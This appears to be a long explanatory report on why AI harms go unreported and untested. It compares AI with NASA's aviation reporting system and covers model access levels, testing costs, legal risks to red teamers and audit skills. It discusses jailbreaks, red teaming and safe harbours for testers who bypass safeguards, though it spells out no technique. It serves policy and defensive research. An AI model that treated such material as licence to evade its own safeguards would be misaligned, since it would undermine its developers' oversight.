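NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System grew out of a crash on 1 December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks before, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no system for telling pilots at other airlines, so the barrier in this case was the lack of a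 reporting channel. Fear was also a known problem. In 1966 Bobbie Allen, a senior US air safety official, had blamed the lack of incident reports on fear of lawsuits, regulation and punishment.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates and punishes pilots, funds the system, but the space agency NASA has operated it since 1976. The rules are in FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). Suppose that a pilot misreads an instruction and flies 500 feet too low, but nothing happens. Her report would go through the following steps:

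1. She fills in the form for pilots, online or on paper with the postage already paid, and sends it to NASA. Air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators have forms of their own.
2. NASA checks whether she has described a crime or an accident. If she has, it passes the report to the authorities with her name on it. Otherwise a specialist analyses the report and can contact her with questions.
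3. NASA stamps the strip of the form that carries her name and contact details, and returns it to her as a receipt. It keeps no copy, and it deletes anything else in the report that could identify her or others.
4. The FAA does not ask for the report and may not use it against her. If it learns of the mistake from somebody else, it can still find that she broke a rule.
5. Even then it will not fine her or suspend her licence, provided that she meets four conditions. The violation was inadvertent. It involved no crime, no accident and no sign that she is unfit to fly. The FAA has not found her in violation during the previous five years. And she can prove that she sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when she learned or should have learned of it.
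6. NASA warns the organisations that can fix the hazard, adds selected reports to a public database, and prints extracts in a monthly newsletter.

The waiver in step 5 gives her a reason to report, because the returned strip proves she reported if the FAA finds out some other way. Confidentiality alone would only have removed a reason to keep quiet. The ten-day limit stops her from waiting to see whether the FAA finds out before she files.

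NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, and has received over 2.3 million in total. In February 2026, a quieter month, it received 8,846, about 69 per cent from pilots and 15 per cent from cabin crew. It issued 36 safety alerts that month, or roughly one for every 250 reports, so most reporters never see a warning based on their own report. They are most likely to get feedback through the newsletter, which has over 1.5 million reads a year.

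These numbers show that many people use the system, but not which feature persuades them. The FAA moved report handling to NASA because it judged that a separate operator would protect anonymity and so bring in more reports. That judgment was informed opinion, not a measured effect. Totals can also be ambiguous. The Air Charter Safety Foundation collects reports from charter flight operators, and in its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) the monthly number of reports falls from 210 in January to 146 in June. The foundation suggests the season, better safety and lower participation as possible causes. A fall in AI incident reports would be just as hard to interpret.

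### What AI reporting lacks

The AIID added just over sixty incidents in June and July 2025, while the aviation system probably received about 20,000 reports. The comparison is unfair because the AIID collects mainly published news, while the aviation system accepts first-hand accounts of small mistakes. But that difference is important. The aviation system accepts a report from a pilot who only flew too low, and a caseworker who noticed a wrong answer before her client acted on it could give a similar account.

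AI incident reporting shares some features of the aviation model. The AI Incident Database (AIID) is independent of developers, accepts anonymous submissions and publishes regular summaries, but it has no agreement with a regulator and no power to protect the people who submit reports. A report to a developer goes to the party with the most to lose from it. Some laws, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, require incident reports to the authorities, but McGregor notes that they cover only the most serious or safety-critical cases, and that nobody has yet built the infrastructure to collect and distribute such data at scale.

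Immunity is harder to copy. The FAA can offer it because the FAA would otherwise impose the penalty. A tenant who got bad advice from a chatbot has broken no rule, so a waiver would not help her. A researcher who fears a legal threat from the developer would need a safe harbour instead. The aviation waiver also covers only the FAA's own penalties, not private lawsuits, so an exact copy would not address the fear that McGregor describes in companies.

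Pilots also differ from chatbot users in what they know and what they are responsible for. A pilot knows from training which altitude she should be at, so she usually recognises a deviation when it happens. She is answerable for it under her licence, and she will fly in the same airspace again. A chatbot user often cannot tell that an answer is wrong, may not use the product again, and does not belong to a profession that expects her to report. Anyone may report to the aviation system, but according to NASA's figures, most reports come from people who work in aviation.

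The analogy works much better for professionals who use AI in their jobs. A nurse who relied on a wrong AI summary of a patient's notes holds a licence, knows what the notes should contain and may fear discipline for not checking. A professional regulator or an employer could promise her something close to the FAA's waiver, on similar conditions. For members of the public, the free form, the receipt and the newsletter are more useful features to copy.

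### Payment, credit, feedback and anonymity

Paying a charity for the hours it spends on a report removes a material barrier, while a reward for each report is meant to motivate people to come forward. The aviation reporting system receives 10,000 reports a month without paying anyone, so payment is not always necessary, though the waiver of penalties may be worth more to a pilot than a small fee.

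Martelaro and colleagues interviewed someone who had worked at a company that paid employees a bonus if they reported a possible failure and it later occurred. The researchers did not measure whether the bonus produced more or better reports. Under this scheme, an employee gets nothing if the company heeds the warning and fixes the fault. Paying for every report would instead reward quantity. Paying only for reports that a reviewer has confirmed seems safer, but it favours people who already know what a convincing report looks like.

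Public credit is a cheaper incentive than payment. The AI Incident Database (AIID) lists a leaderboard of its top submitters and a calendar of contributions by submitter under *Apps and Summaries*. Agarwal and Nene record the database as offering no incentive, which is true of money but overlooks this recognition. The recognition evidently has not produced a broad base of contributors, and a ranking with the editors at the top may even lead newcomers to think that others are already doing the work. For a charity, a letter confirming that its report led to a correction would probably be worth more than a place on a leaderboard, because it could show the letter to its funders.

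The case for giving reporters feedback rests on a plausible mechanism and the example of aviation, but no test has separated the effect of feedback from that of aviation's other features. Feedback addresses the expectation that nothing will change, which payment and credit do not. Reporters need at least a receipt, and then need to know what the developer decided, even if it decided to do nothing. The AIID's experience suggests that developers will rarely volunteer this information, so feedback may depend on a regulator that can demand a reply. Publishing other people's reports is easier to arrange, and it could also show a tenant or a caseworker that people like them take part.

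Anonymity helps people who fear exposure, and the AIID's 96 unnamed submissions suggest some demand for it, although a few of those people may simply have left the name field blank. But nobody can ask an anonymous reporter which version of the chatbot she used, tell her the outcome or give her credit. Official channels also have their own rules about identity, which may rule out anonymity. The aviation system offers confidentiality instead. NASA knows who the reporter is for long enough to ask questions, then removes the name. This arrangement is better for the housing charity, but whoever receives its reports would also have to delete other identifying details, as NASA does, because a landlord could recognise a client from the street and week in which she lost her home.

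## Material barriers of access, money and legal risk

The housing charity may want to test the chatbot but lack the model access, staff hours or legal permission it needs to do so. How much each of these barriers matters depends on what the charity wants to find out.

### Levels of access to a model

Most people use a model through a chat window, typing one question at a time. A programming interface, or API, lets a tester's own software send thousands of prompts and save the answers. Neither method gives access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model answers. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone with the right hardware can run the model. Others keep them private but let a few evaluators examine the model more closely than the public can.

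Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, classify the access that evaluators may receive when they check, for example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send prompts and read the output. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings and the ability to fine-tune it, or train it further on the evaluator's own examples. White-box access gives a full view of the internal workings and full control over the fine-tuning. The scheme mainly concerns access before release, so the table adds the two routes open to everyone.

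| Access | What the tester can do | What the results can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public chat window | Type questions into the finished product | This product gave this answer on this date |
| Commercial API | Send many prompts automatically, sometimes to a named version | An error rate for the model, without the instructions and filters that a downstream product adds |
| Black-box access before release | Query an unreleased model, sometimes with its safeguards off or its reasoning visible | The model can or did do something dangerous, while the developer can still delay the release |
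| Grey-box access | See how likely the model is to choose each word, and fine-tune it | A closer estimate of what the model could do in the wrong hands |
| White-box access | Inspect and alter the model's internal states | Evidence of hidden abilities that prompts alone would miss |

One documented example is enough for a tester at any of these levels to show that a model does something harmful, but showing that it does not is much harder. If the public version refuses a question about a virus, either a safeguard blocked the answer or the model did not know it, and an outsider cannot tell which. An evaluator with a version that never refuses can tell, but still sees only the answers to the prompts she thought of.

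Grey-box access can also greatly reduce how often a tester must repeat a question. Suppose the chatbot has a 12 per cent chance of wrongly answering "yes" when a tenant asks whether a landlord may change the locks. A volunteer who asks five times has a 53 per cent chance (0.88 to the fifth power) of getting five correct answers and missing the fault. A tester who could see the probability of each possible next word would see the 12 per cent chance in a single run. This works best when one word decides the answer, which is rarely true of legal advice.

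Evaluators also need information about the model and enough time to use it. Charnock and colleagues combine information with model access into three levels:

- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, and might suit a minor update or a low-risk model.
- AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, and might suit a release with much greater capabilities.
- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, and might suit cases where the decision to release depends on the evaluation.

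The access levels are meant to define the "appropriate" access that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for but leaves undefined. The code does set a minimum of 20 business days for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less.

The housing charity has little use for white-box access because it wants to know what the website's chatbot tells tenants, not what the underlying model could do if somebody retrained it. Two items from the lowest tier of disclosure would help it more: the system prompt, which contains the model's standing instructions, and a list of the filters in use. But the website's operator writes the system prompt and may add its own filters, so even a generous agreement between the model's developer and outside evaluators would not supply them.

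### Models that change or stay restricted

If the charity finds nine dangerous answers in a hundred in March and four in June, it will want to know whether the website rewrote its instructions, the developer replaced the model, or either company added a filter. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a review supported by the Mozilla Foundation, examined OpenAI, Google, Cohere, Anthropic, Midjourney and Inflection and found that most did not give researchers clear and stable versions of their models to test.

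A fixed version number solves only part of the problem, because filters can change separately from the model. For instance, the image generators Dall-E and Gemini had filters that added a request for diversity to users' prompts for pictures of people. A tester who saw only her own prompt and the picture would have attributed the result to the model.

In 2024, Google already offered stable versions of Gemini and published each one's withdrawal date. This helps someone testing through the API, but a tenant gets whichever version the website's operator has chosen. The charity can at least record the date of every answer and repeat the same questions later. It could then report any improvement in the product without claiming to know who made it.

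A tester who downloads a model's published weights has her own copy, so the model stays the same between tests. However, *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model that is available from one that people can use. It estimates that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally would take at least eight specialised processors, costing about $200,000 together, even with the model's numbers stored at reduced precision. DeepSeek v3 needed at least $256,000 of equipment. Renting machines by the hour avoids most of the initial cost. Some much smaller models run on a personal computer, but testing one will not tell the charity much about the large model that misled its clients.

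In 2026 developers also released some frontier models only to selected organisations. This may keep dangerous capabilities from attackers, but it also prevents most independent testers from examining the models. A charity without access can test the previous model and guess how far its findings apply to the new one. If a selected company builds a public product on the restricted model, tenants might be using a model that the charity cannot test through the API. They could still report the product's bad answers, but their advisers could not check whether the model or the company's additions caused them.

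### What a test costs

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Suppose a tester sends 500 prompts five times each, for a total of 2,500 runs, and each run uses 500 input tokens at $4 per million and 1,000 output tokens at $20 per million. The input costs $5 and the output costs $50, for a total of $55. Spending two minutes reading each answer would take about 83 hours, so labour would cost more than the tokens at any wage above 66 cents an hour.

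The charity's own plan has sixty questions. Asking each one five times would cost $6.60, and each of its two markers would spend ten hours reading the answers. Its lawyer also has to write the correct answers, and if the website has no API, volunteers have to type in all 300 questions by hand. Free credits from a developer would therefore help very little, because they would cover the $6.60 but not the hours of work.

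The balance changes when the system under test is an agent, an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, such as searching a website and filling in a form. At each step the software usually sends the model the whole record so far, so the tester pays for the early pages repeatedly. For example, if the record starts at 2,000 tokens and each of 100 steps adds 2,000 more, 500 of them written by the model, then in one attempt the model reads 2,000 × (1 + 2 + ... + 100), or 10.1 million, tokens and writes 50,000.

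| | 500 questions, five runs each | 500 agent tasks, five attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 1.25 million tokens | 25.25 billion tokens |
| Output | 2.5 million tokens | 125 million tokens |
| Charge at $4 and $20 per million | $55 | $103,500 |
| Marking by people | 83 hours | Very little, if software can check the result |

Some companies charge less for text that the model has just processed. Solaiman and colleagues list DeepSeek's price as $0.07 per million tokens for repeated input and $0.27 for new input. A proportional discount would cut the agent test to about $30,000, still far more than a small charity could spend on one test. Shorter tasks cost much less, because the input grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

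Computing is the main cost here only if software can mark the attempts, for instance by checking whether the agent booked the right repair. Each record would run to about 150,000 words and take a person around ten hours to read. Reading all 2,500 would take 25,000 hours, and labour would again cost more than computing. The charity could read a small sample, but it could not estimate the rate of a rare failure from it.

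Specialists also complain about lack of time. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics about what stopped them from doing research with human participants. On a scale from 0 to 4, lack of time averaged 2.6 and lack of funding 2.3, a small difference. The question did not cover testing models by computer, which one interviewee said cost less than $1,000 a paper. Another interviewee had to abandon a $300,000 study of how people work with AI after losing a grant.

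The comparison is closest for a participatory audit, which also depends on recruiting people and listening to them. Most of the researchers worked in universities, where research is part of the job, whereas a caseworker who works on an audit has less time for clients. Interviewees also said that non-profits often lack a formal body to review the ethics of research on people. One non-profit manager dealt with this by paying for student fellowships at universities. The housing charity could do the same, but it would need money and a university partner.

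In 2024, according to Harrington and Vermeulen, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Inflection offered subsidised API access to researchers who applied. OpenAI took four to six weeks to review an application. A public scheme in the United States, the National AI Research Resource pilot, distributed credits donated by companies, but only to researchers based in the country, and Anthropic's donation did not cover research on model safety. These subsidies and credits help with agent evaluations and large samples, but they don't pay for people to read the answers.

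### Terms of service and anti-hacking law

Testers who can afford the work may still break the developer's rules by doing it. All six developers in the Mozilla-supported review prohibited users from generating harmful content, but safety testers often try to produce it. A developer monitoring its users cannot easily tell a researcher looking for weaknesses from an attacker. Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* says that a broad ban on "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection" can also deter testers.

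The most immediate penalty is losing the account. Harrington and Vermeulen thought suspensions were fairly rare, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended people doing research in the public interest. Midjourney closed several paid accounts, without a refund, after researchers tested whether its image generator would reproduce copyrighted material. Few developers offered an adequate way to appeal. An organisation that uses the same account for its ordinary work could lose access for that work too.

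Anti-hacking law poses a more remote but more frightening risk. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, or to exceed authorised access in order to obtain information, and it also lets companies sue. In *Van Buren v United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the second offence by ruling that someone entitled to open a database does not commit it just by using the database for an improper purpose. By that reasoning, a tester who types prompts into her own account has arguably only broken a contract. But the Court left open whether a person must get past a technical barrier to break the law, and Harrington and Vermeulen consider red teamers' legal position uncertain.

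In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the Act. The policy does not stop a company from suing, and it may not cover tests of a model's outputs. Ilona Cohen is the chief legal officer of HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws to other firms. She said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the department's wording did not necessarily apply to all AI research. European law is no clearer, because an EU directive requires member states to criminalise attacks on information systems but only suggests that they provide lawful ways to detect and report weaknesses.

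The risk depends heavily on what the tester asks. The housing charity would send ordinary questions about tenancies, which usage policies are unlikely to forbid, though sending them automatically with software might break a rule. A suicide-prevention charity that checks whether a chatbot will describe methods of self-harm has to request prohibited content. Both charities may abandon their tests if they cannot afford a lawyer to explain what the rules allow. The evidence for this deterrent effect is researchers' reported unease, not a count of abandoned tests.

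### The proposals of March 2025

In March 2025 Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors proposed a way to lower several of these barriers at once. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, borrowed much of their plan from software security, where outsiders have long reported flaws to companies. It has three parts:

- **Standard flaw reports and rules for testers.** A report would identify the system, describe the flaw, explain how to reproduce it and name the policy it violates. For a harmful answer, it should also give the rate at which such answers appear.
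- **Disclosure programmes with a safe harbour.** Each developer would accept reports about safety as well as security, allow anonymous reporting, and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. It could also pay rewards for flaws.
- **Shared infrastructure.** A coordination centre would pass each report to every company that might have the same flaw, and later to the public.

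Only the safe harbour removes a material barrier directly. The first part mostly helps people who do not know what to write, and the third helps people who do not know whom to tell. The third would be especially useful to the housing charity, which may not know whose model the website uses. A tenant with a single screenshot would have trouble providing the recommended error rate, though the charity could provide one from its test.

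The proposal came from a broad group, but two of its co-authors worked for HackerOne, which sells disclosure programmes and so has a commercial interest in the solution. *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, by Cohen and Sherrets, describes the company's own campaign to extend the Department of Justice's protection to AI research. This interest doesn't make the legal problem less real, but it is a reason to look separately at whether developers have accepted the solution.

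### What developers had adopted by 2026

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer of general-purpose models offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators. Protection had grown by 2026, but unevenly.

In January 2026, HackerOne launched the widest promise to testers, the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, as a standard text that its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). It did not name any that had. A company that adopts the statement agrees not to sue good-faith testers, even if they bypass technical safeguards. The company also gives them a limited exemption from conflicting terms of service and agrees to make it known that their work was in good faith if someone else sues them.

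In March 2026 OpenAI widened its reward programme to pay for reports of some safety problems that are not security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic runs a separate reward scheme for safety, described in its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) for security contains a safe harbour and was still in force in mid-2026.

| Programme or promise | What it covers | What it leaves out |
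|---|---|---|
| HackerOne's standard text | Good-faith testing of the adopting company's own AI systems | AI systems that belong to anyone else |
| OpenAI's safety rewards | Hijacked agents, leaks of company information and abuse of accounts, with other direct routes to harm case by case | Jailbreaks, and breaches of content policy that cause no demonstrable harm |
| Anthropic's safety rewards | General techniques that reliably defeat its safeguards | Narrow techniques that work only on particular prompts |
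| Anthropic's disclosure policy | Technical weaknesses in its websites and applications | Red teaming and adversarial testing of models, and the content of their answers |

A jailbreak is a request worded so that the model ignores its safeguards. Anthropic welcomes reports of jailbreaks by email, but it excludes model testing from the policy that contains its legal promise to researchers. It also decides at its sole discretion whether a researcher acted in good faith. A cautious trustee would probably not find these terms reassuring. Anthropic may have offered more protection elsewhere. It closed an older HackerOne programme to new reports in May 2026. The listing at that time (Anthropic, 2026) showed HackerOne's safe harbour for security research, but the field for the AI version was empty. The programme that replaced it could have different terms.

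It is not always clear whether safe harbours cover people without a university post. HackerOne's text and Anthropic's policy do not require an academic affiliation. But the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* records that OpenAI extended its safe harbour in 2024 to "academic model safety research", which leaves a charity unsure whether it qualifies. OpenAI also asks applicants to its rewards programme for biological risks to state their affiliation and experience and to sign a non-disclosure agreement, though selecting applicants makes more sense for biological risks than for tenancy advice.

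Whatever its status, the housing charity would also need permission from the property website whose chatbot it tests, because a promise from the company behind the model does not bind the website. A small downstream provider may never have considered whether to give such permission.

There has been some progress since August 2024, when Harrington and Vermeulen reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Cohere rewarded reports of security flaws, but only OpenAI and Anthropic gave an explicit safe harbour for security research. It was unclear whether any developer protected people who reported safety problems. By 2026 a ready-made safe harbour promise for AI research existed, and OpenAI was paying for a wider range of flaws. Shared infrastructure seems to have developed more slowly, since Longpre was still proposing a common form, FLARE-AI, in 2026.

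Closer access to models has depended on the developer and sometimes on being personally selected. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) lists DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI as having published the weights of frontier models. Anthropic gave employee-level access to one outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt of the research organisation Redwood Research. That arrangement may produce excellent research, but it has no open application process.

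### Why developers restrict access

Developers have serious reasons for caution, though not all of them apply to every tester. Handing out a model with its safeguards off is dangerous. Grey-box access can also expose trade secrets, as Charnock and colleagues point out, because an evaluator may be able to work out a model's size and design from its word probabilities. Arranging safe access takes staff time, and a long evaluation may delay a release.

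Supporters of outside access reply that other industries handle similar risks. A developer can give an evaluator a temporary account, keep the weights on its own servers, log the evaluator's activity, and show sensitive documents in a secure room. A standard contract and a single contact person would reduce the work for staff. These measures seem practical for a few professional evaluators, but a small charity may be unable to meet the security conditions. A non-disclosure agreement could also stop it from publishing conclusions the developer disliked.

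Developers can use simpler controls to reduce the risk of misuse in tests of public products. At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, Anthropic, Google, Cohere and OpenAI supplied models through accounts that would not be banned for inappropriate prompts, and participants worked on secured laptops. The same approach could let the suicide-prevention charity run its test at a scheduled time without losing its account, though someone at the developer would have to approve it.

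Privacy is a strong reason to refuse requests for other people's conversations. Anthropic, for example, tells security researchers in its policy to avoid reading communications on its systems. The housing charity doesn't request such conversations because it writes its own questions, though it has to keep its clients' details out of them.

Commercial interest is harder to separate from these reasons, because the developer decides both what is safe to share and who may examine its product. Harrington and Vermeulen warn that developers can favour research that suits their priorities or threatens them less. They recommend an access programme run by an independent intermediary. Its entry rules would matter a great deal to non-specialists. Existing EU rules, including the Digital Services Act, define researchers by their affiliation with a research organisation, which may exclude people at bodies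 that also campaign. A housing charity that argues for tenants' rights could fail that test even if it was the first to find a fault in an AI system.

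## Skills barriers and guided auditing tools

A charity may have an account, enough staff hours and permission to test a chatbot, but it still has to turn its worry about tenants into a finding that a developer or regulator would take seriously. If its staff don't know how, training can help, as can a tool that does part of the work or guides them through it. Researchers call this kind of help scaffolding, meaning prompts, examples and ordered steps that get a person through a task they can't yet do alone.

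### Seven skills in an audit

An audit draws on at least seven skills, and a person can be good at some and bad at others.

| Skill | What the housing charity has to do | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a harm | See that the answer about locks could cost a tenant her home | The answer is fluent and polite, so nobody checks it |
| Stating it precisely | "Tells tenants that a landlord may evict them without a court order" | "Gives bad housing advice", which two markers would understand differently |
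| Choosing a measure | Count dangerous answers per hundred questions | Count every mistake, so a wrong phone number weighs as much as an illegal eviction |
| Sampling cases | Draw questions from those that tenants really ask | Use only the questions that have already produced bad answers |
| Running the test | Ask each question in a new conversation and save everything | Correct the chatbot halfway through, which can change its later answers |
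| Interpreting the result | Work out how far the true rate could be from the measured one | Treat a test with no failures as proof of safety |
| Writing it up | Give the questions, method, date and version, so others can repeat the test | Send three screenshots and a conclusion |

Early mistakes carry through to the end. If the two markers disagree about what "bad housing advice" means, marking more answers won't fix the problem.

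Some tasks need fewer of these skills. A flaw report based on one documented answer requires no sampling. Red teaming does not require it either, and people mainly need to learn how to provoke failures. Evaluation software can send the questions and save the answers, but somebody still has to choose the questions. An organisation's report form may also require other knowledge.

A system that impresses people can weaken their ability to notice harms, even though this seems to be a skill they bring with them. In *All Eyes on the Ranker*, Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people to audit a search engine for Wikipedia articles. It ranked results either by matching the words in the query or with a neural model that took account of their meaning. For the query "famous doctor", the word-matching version scored 0.09 on a standard measure of ranking quality, while the neural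 version scored 1, the maximum. The workshops also included a ranking that the researchers had manipulated. Participants had come to trust the more convincing system, examined its results less critically and let manipulations pass. Many of them were students or university staff and one was a software engineer, so inexperience with computers probably doesn't explain this.

A frontier model's wrong answers are usually as fluent as its right ones, so its users may be at similar risk. The charity has some protection because its lawyer writes down the correct answers before anyone opens the chatbot.

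### Where the Glasgow participants got stuck

The most detailed evidence on the other skills comes from workshops led by the University of Glasgow. *Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI* (Di Campli San Vito, Fringi and Johnston, 2026) reported them at CHI 2026, a large conference on human-computer interaction. The workshops used two systems that make predictions about people. Scottish Patients at Risk of Readmission and Admission (SPARRA) estimates how likely a person is to need emergency hospital admission in the next year. It produces a monthly score for about 80 per cent of people living in Scotland, according to *PHAWM*, a page from Responsible AI UK, the programme that funds the research. The School Attachment Monitor (SAM) is a prototype that analyses the speech of children aged 5 to 9 to help psychologists and psychiatrists understand the children's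 bonds with their caregivers.

The researchers asked seventeen people without AI expertise, including patient representatives, teachers and parents, to identify each system's possible impacts, decide how to measure them and suggest how an auditing tool should work. Participants easily named impacts, including some missing from current lists of AI harms. According to the University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (2026), they found measurement daunting. They struggled to devise measures on their own but responded well to step-by-step prompts and examples of measures others had used.

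Participants responded well to the prompts, but better measures would have been stronger evidence that the prompts helped. To show an improvement, the researchers would have needed to compare measures that people wrote with and without the prompts. Participants did want to be involved and had plenty to say about harm, so neither motivation nor noticing it was the main obstacle.

An earlier paper, *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence is Safe and Trustworthy* (Di Campli San Vito, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), describes the SPARRA workshops in more detail. The researchers held three two-hour sessions in late 2024 and paid participants £40 per session. They chose 12 of the 96 people who volunteered, giving priority to under-represented and marginalised groups. Ten returned for the second session and nine for the third.

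Participants identified harms in the first session, and the facilitators condensed these into a list of seven. Participants rated each harm for likelihood and impact in the second session. The ratings clustered closely, but the highest-rated harm was clearly that SPARRA might give inaccurate scores to patients with little access to resources, who might then get a diagnosis too late.

The facilitators then explained what measures are and showed the group those already in use for SPARRA. Participants took a long time to develop their own measures, which often did not relate directly to the harm. Several wanted to compare the average SPARRA score of patients with low access to resources with that of everyone else, and the system would pass if the two averages matched.

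This measure can pass a system that underestimates one group's risk. Suppose SPARRA gives both groups an average risk of 10 per cent, so it passes, but over the next year 15 per cent of the patients with low access go into hospital as emergencies, against 10 per cent of the others. SPARRA would have underestimated the first group's risk by a third. The measure can also fail a system that is working properly, because a group at higher risk should have a higher average score. Comparing each group's predicted risk with its actual admissions would avoid both mistakes. It would still miss patients who needed hospital treatment and never got it, who may be the people the participants were most worried about.

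The participants also lacked data they needed, a barrier that better skills could not remove. They discovered this only when they tried to choose a measure. They proposed using income or employment status to identify patients with low access to resources, but SPARRA does not use this information and the underlying data do not include it. The public also has no access to the detailed SPARRA dataset. Di Campli San Vito and colleagues suggest that an audit should report such gaps to developers, who may have to collect more data before anyone can finish the audit.

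Choosing a measure also depends partly on values. People without AI expertise often define fairness differently from AI experts, according to work cited in *I think this is fair* (2025). A facilitator who replaces a participant's measure may be correcting a technical mistake or overruling an opinion about what is fair. She can find out which by describing a case like the one above and asking the participant whether the system should pass.

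People seem to find it easier to choose indicators from a list. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) describes a project at Geneva University Hospitals that first asked people what they knew about AI transparency. Of 29 respondents, 13 had never come across the idea, yet 25 rated it important or very important. A panel of health professionals, patients, carers, students, administrators and software developers then considered 26 possible indicators of transparency and kept 18. Participants could choose among indicators of a concept that was new to many of them, but they did not have to work out how to measure it.

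### Sixty questions and no failures

Interpreting test results can be just as difficult. Suppose the housing charity asks the chatbot each of its sixty questions once and gets no dangerous answers. The true failure rate could still be about 5 per cent, but the trustees might conclude that the chatbot is safe.

To see why, let *p* be the share of tenants' questions that get a dangerous answer. A question picked at random gets a safe answer with probability 1 − *p*, so sixty such questions all get safe answers with probability (1 − *p*)^60. If *p* is 1 per cent, that probability is 55 per cent, so a chatbot that gives a dangerous answer to one question in a hundred would pass the test without a failure more often than not. If *p* is 5 per cent, a clean result is unlikely but quite possible, with a probability of 4.6 per cent.

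Statisticians commonly set the limit at the failure rate *p* that would produce a clean result only 5 per cent of the time. For *n* questions, *p* solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, a shortcut known as the "rule of three". For sixty questions it gives 3/60, or 5 per cent, and the exact answer is 4.9 per cent.

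The rule gives an upper limit, so the charity can say that the chatbot's failure rate is probably below 5 per cent, but not that it is 5 per cent. If a thousand tenants a month each ask a question, a test with no failures is consistent with anywhere from zero to about fifty dangerous answers a month. Lowering the limit to 1 per cent would take 300 questions, or ten hours of reading for each marker at two minutes an answer. Lowering it to 0.1 per cent would take 3,000 questions and 100 hours.

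The charity can't get round this by asking the same sixty questions five times each. With 300 answers, the rule would seem to give a limit of 1 per cent, but the chatbot may be reliably right about some subjects and reliably wrong about others. In the extreme case, it always answers a given question the same way, so the four repeats add nothing and the limit is still 5 per cent. Repeats are still useful for finding answers that vary.

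The calculation also assumes that the charity drew its questions at random from those that tenants ask. If the lawyer picked sixty clear, typical questions, the result does not cover a tenant who leaves out the date of her notice or confuses the landlord with the letting agent, and no formula can correct for this. The rule applies only when there are no failures. With one failure in sixty, the upper limit rises to nearly 8 per cent.

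Comparisons over time need similar care. If the charity found nine dangerous answers in a hundred in March and four in June, the difference could be due to chance rather than an improvement in the chatbot. Even if the true rate were 6.5 per cent in both months, two random samples of a hundred questions would differ by five or more dangerous answers about one time in five.

A caseworker does not have to learn this algebra. A guided tool could show "no failures in 60 questions, but the true rate could be as high as 5 per cent" beside the result and prompt her to explain how she chose the questions. Interpretation may be the easiest skill in the table to build into software, because the same short calculation works for every audit that counts failures.

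### The PHAWM workbench

The Glasgow workshops belong to a larger project called Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies (PHAWM). It involves seven British universities and has £3.5 million in funding. In February 2026 it released a free, open-source workbench for people without much background in AI, together with written guidance for organisations. The University of Glasgow's *Research project launches free tool to make AI safer and more trustworthy* (2026) describes an audit in four stages:

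1. The organisation that starts the audit, which the project calls the instigator, describes the AI system in plain language.
2. The instigator invites people who use the system or whom its decisions will affect.
3. Each participant considers how the system bears on his or her own life or work. The tool then helps participants to identify good and bad impacts, create measures for them and judge whether the system meets their criteria. The system passes or fails on the criteria that each participant has set.
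4. The instigator collects the results, looks for areas of concern and can draw up a plan of action.

The third stage addresses the skills that the workshop participants found hardest and keeps their disagreements visible. If the chatbot gives three dangerous answers in a hundred, a tenant who set her limit at five would pass it, and one who would accept none would fail it. Averaging their opinions would hide their disagreement about how much risk is acceptable.

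Pass and fail are rather crude verdicts for this purpose. The workshop participants felt constrained by having only those two and suggested a third for impacts that fit neither. A verdict of "not enough evidence" would also be more accurate when the sample is too small. If sixty questions produced no failures, both tenants would pass the chatbot, although sixty questions cannot show that it meets the stricter tenant's standard.

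The workbench gives participants a choice of harms and measures, but the instigator decides whom to invite and what to do with the results. Nothing in the four stages requires a developer to reply or lets participants publish a verdict that the instigator dislikes. Participants would have more influence if the housing charity were the instigator. The university says organisations can also use the tool to assess products they are thinking of buying, so the instigator need not be the developer. The charity would still have to describe the chatbot in the first stage, and might know little about it beyond what users can see.

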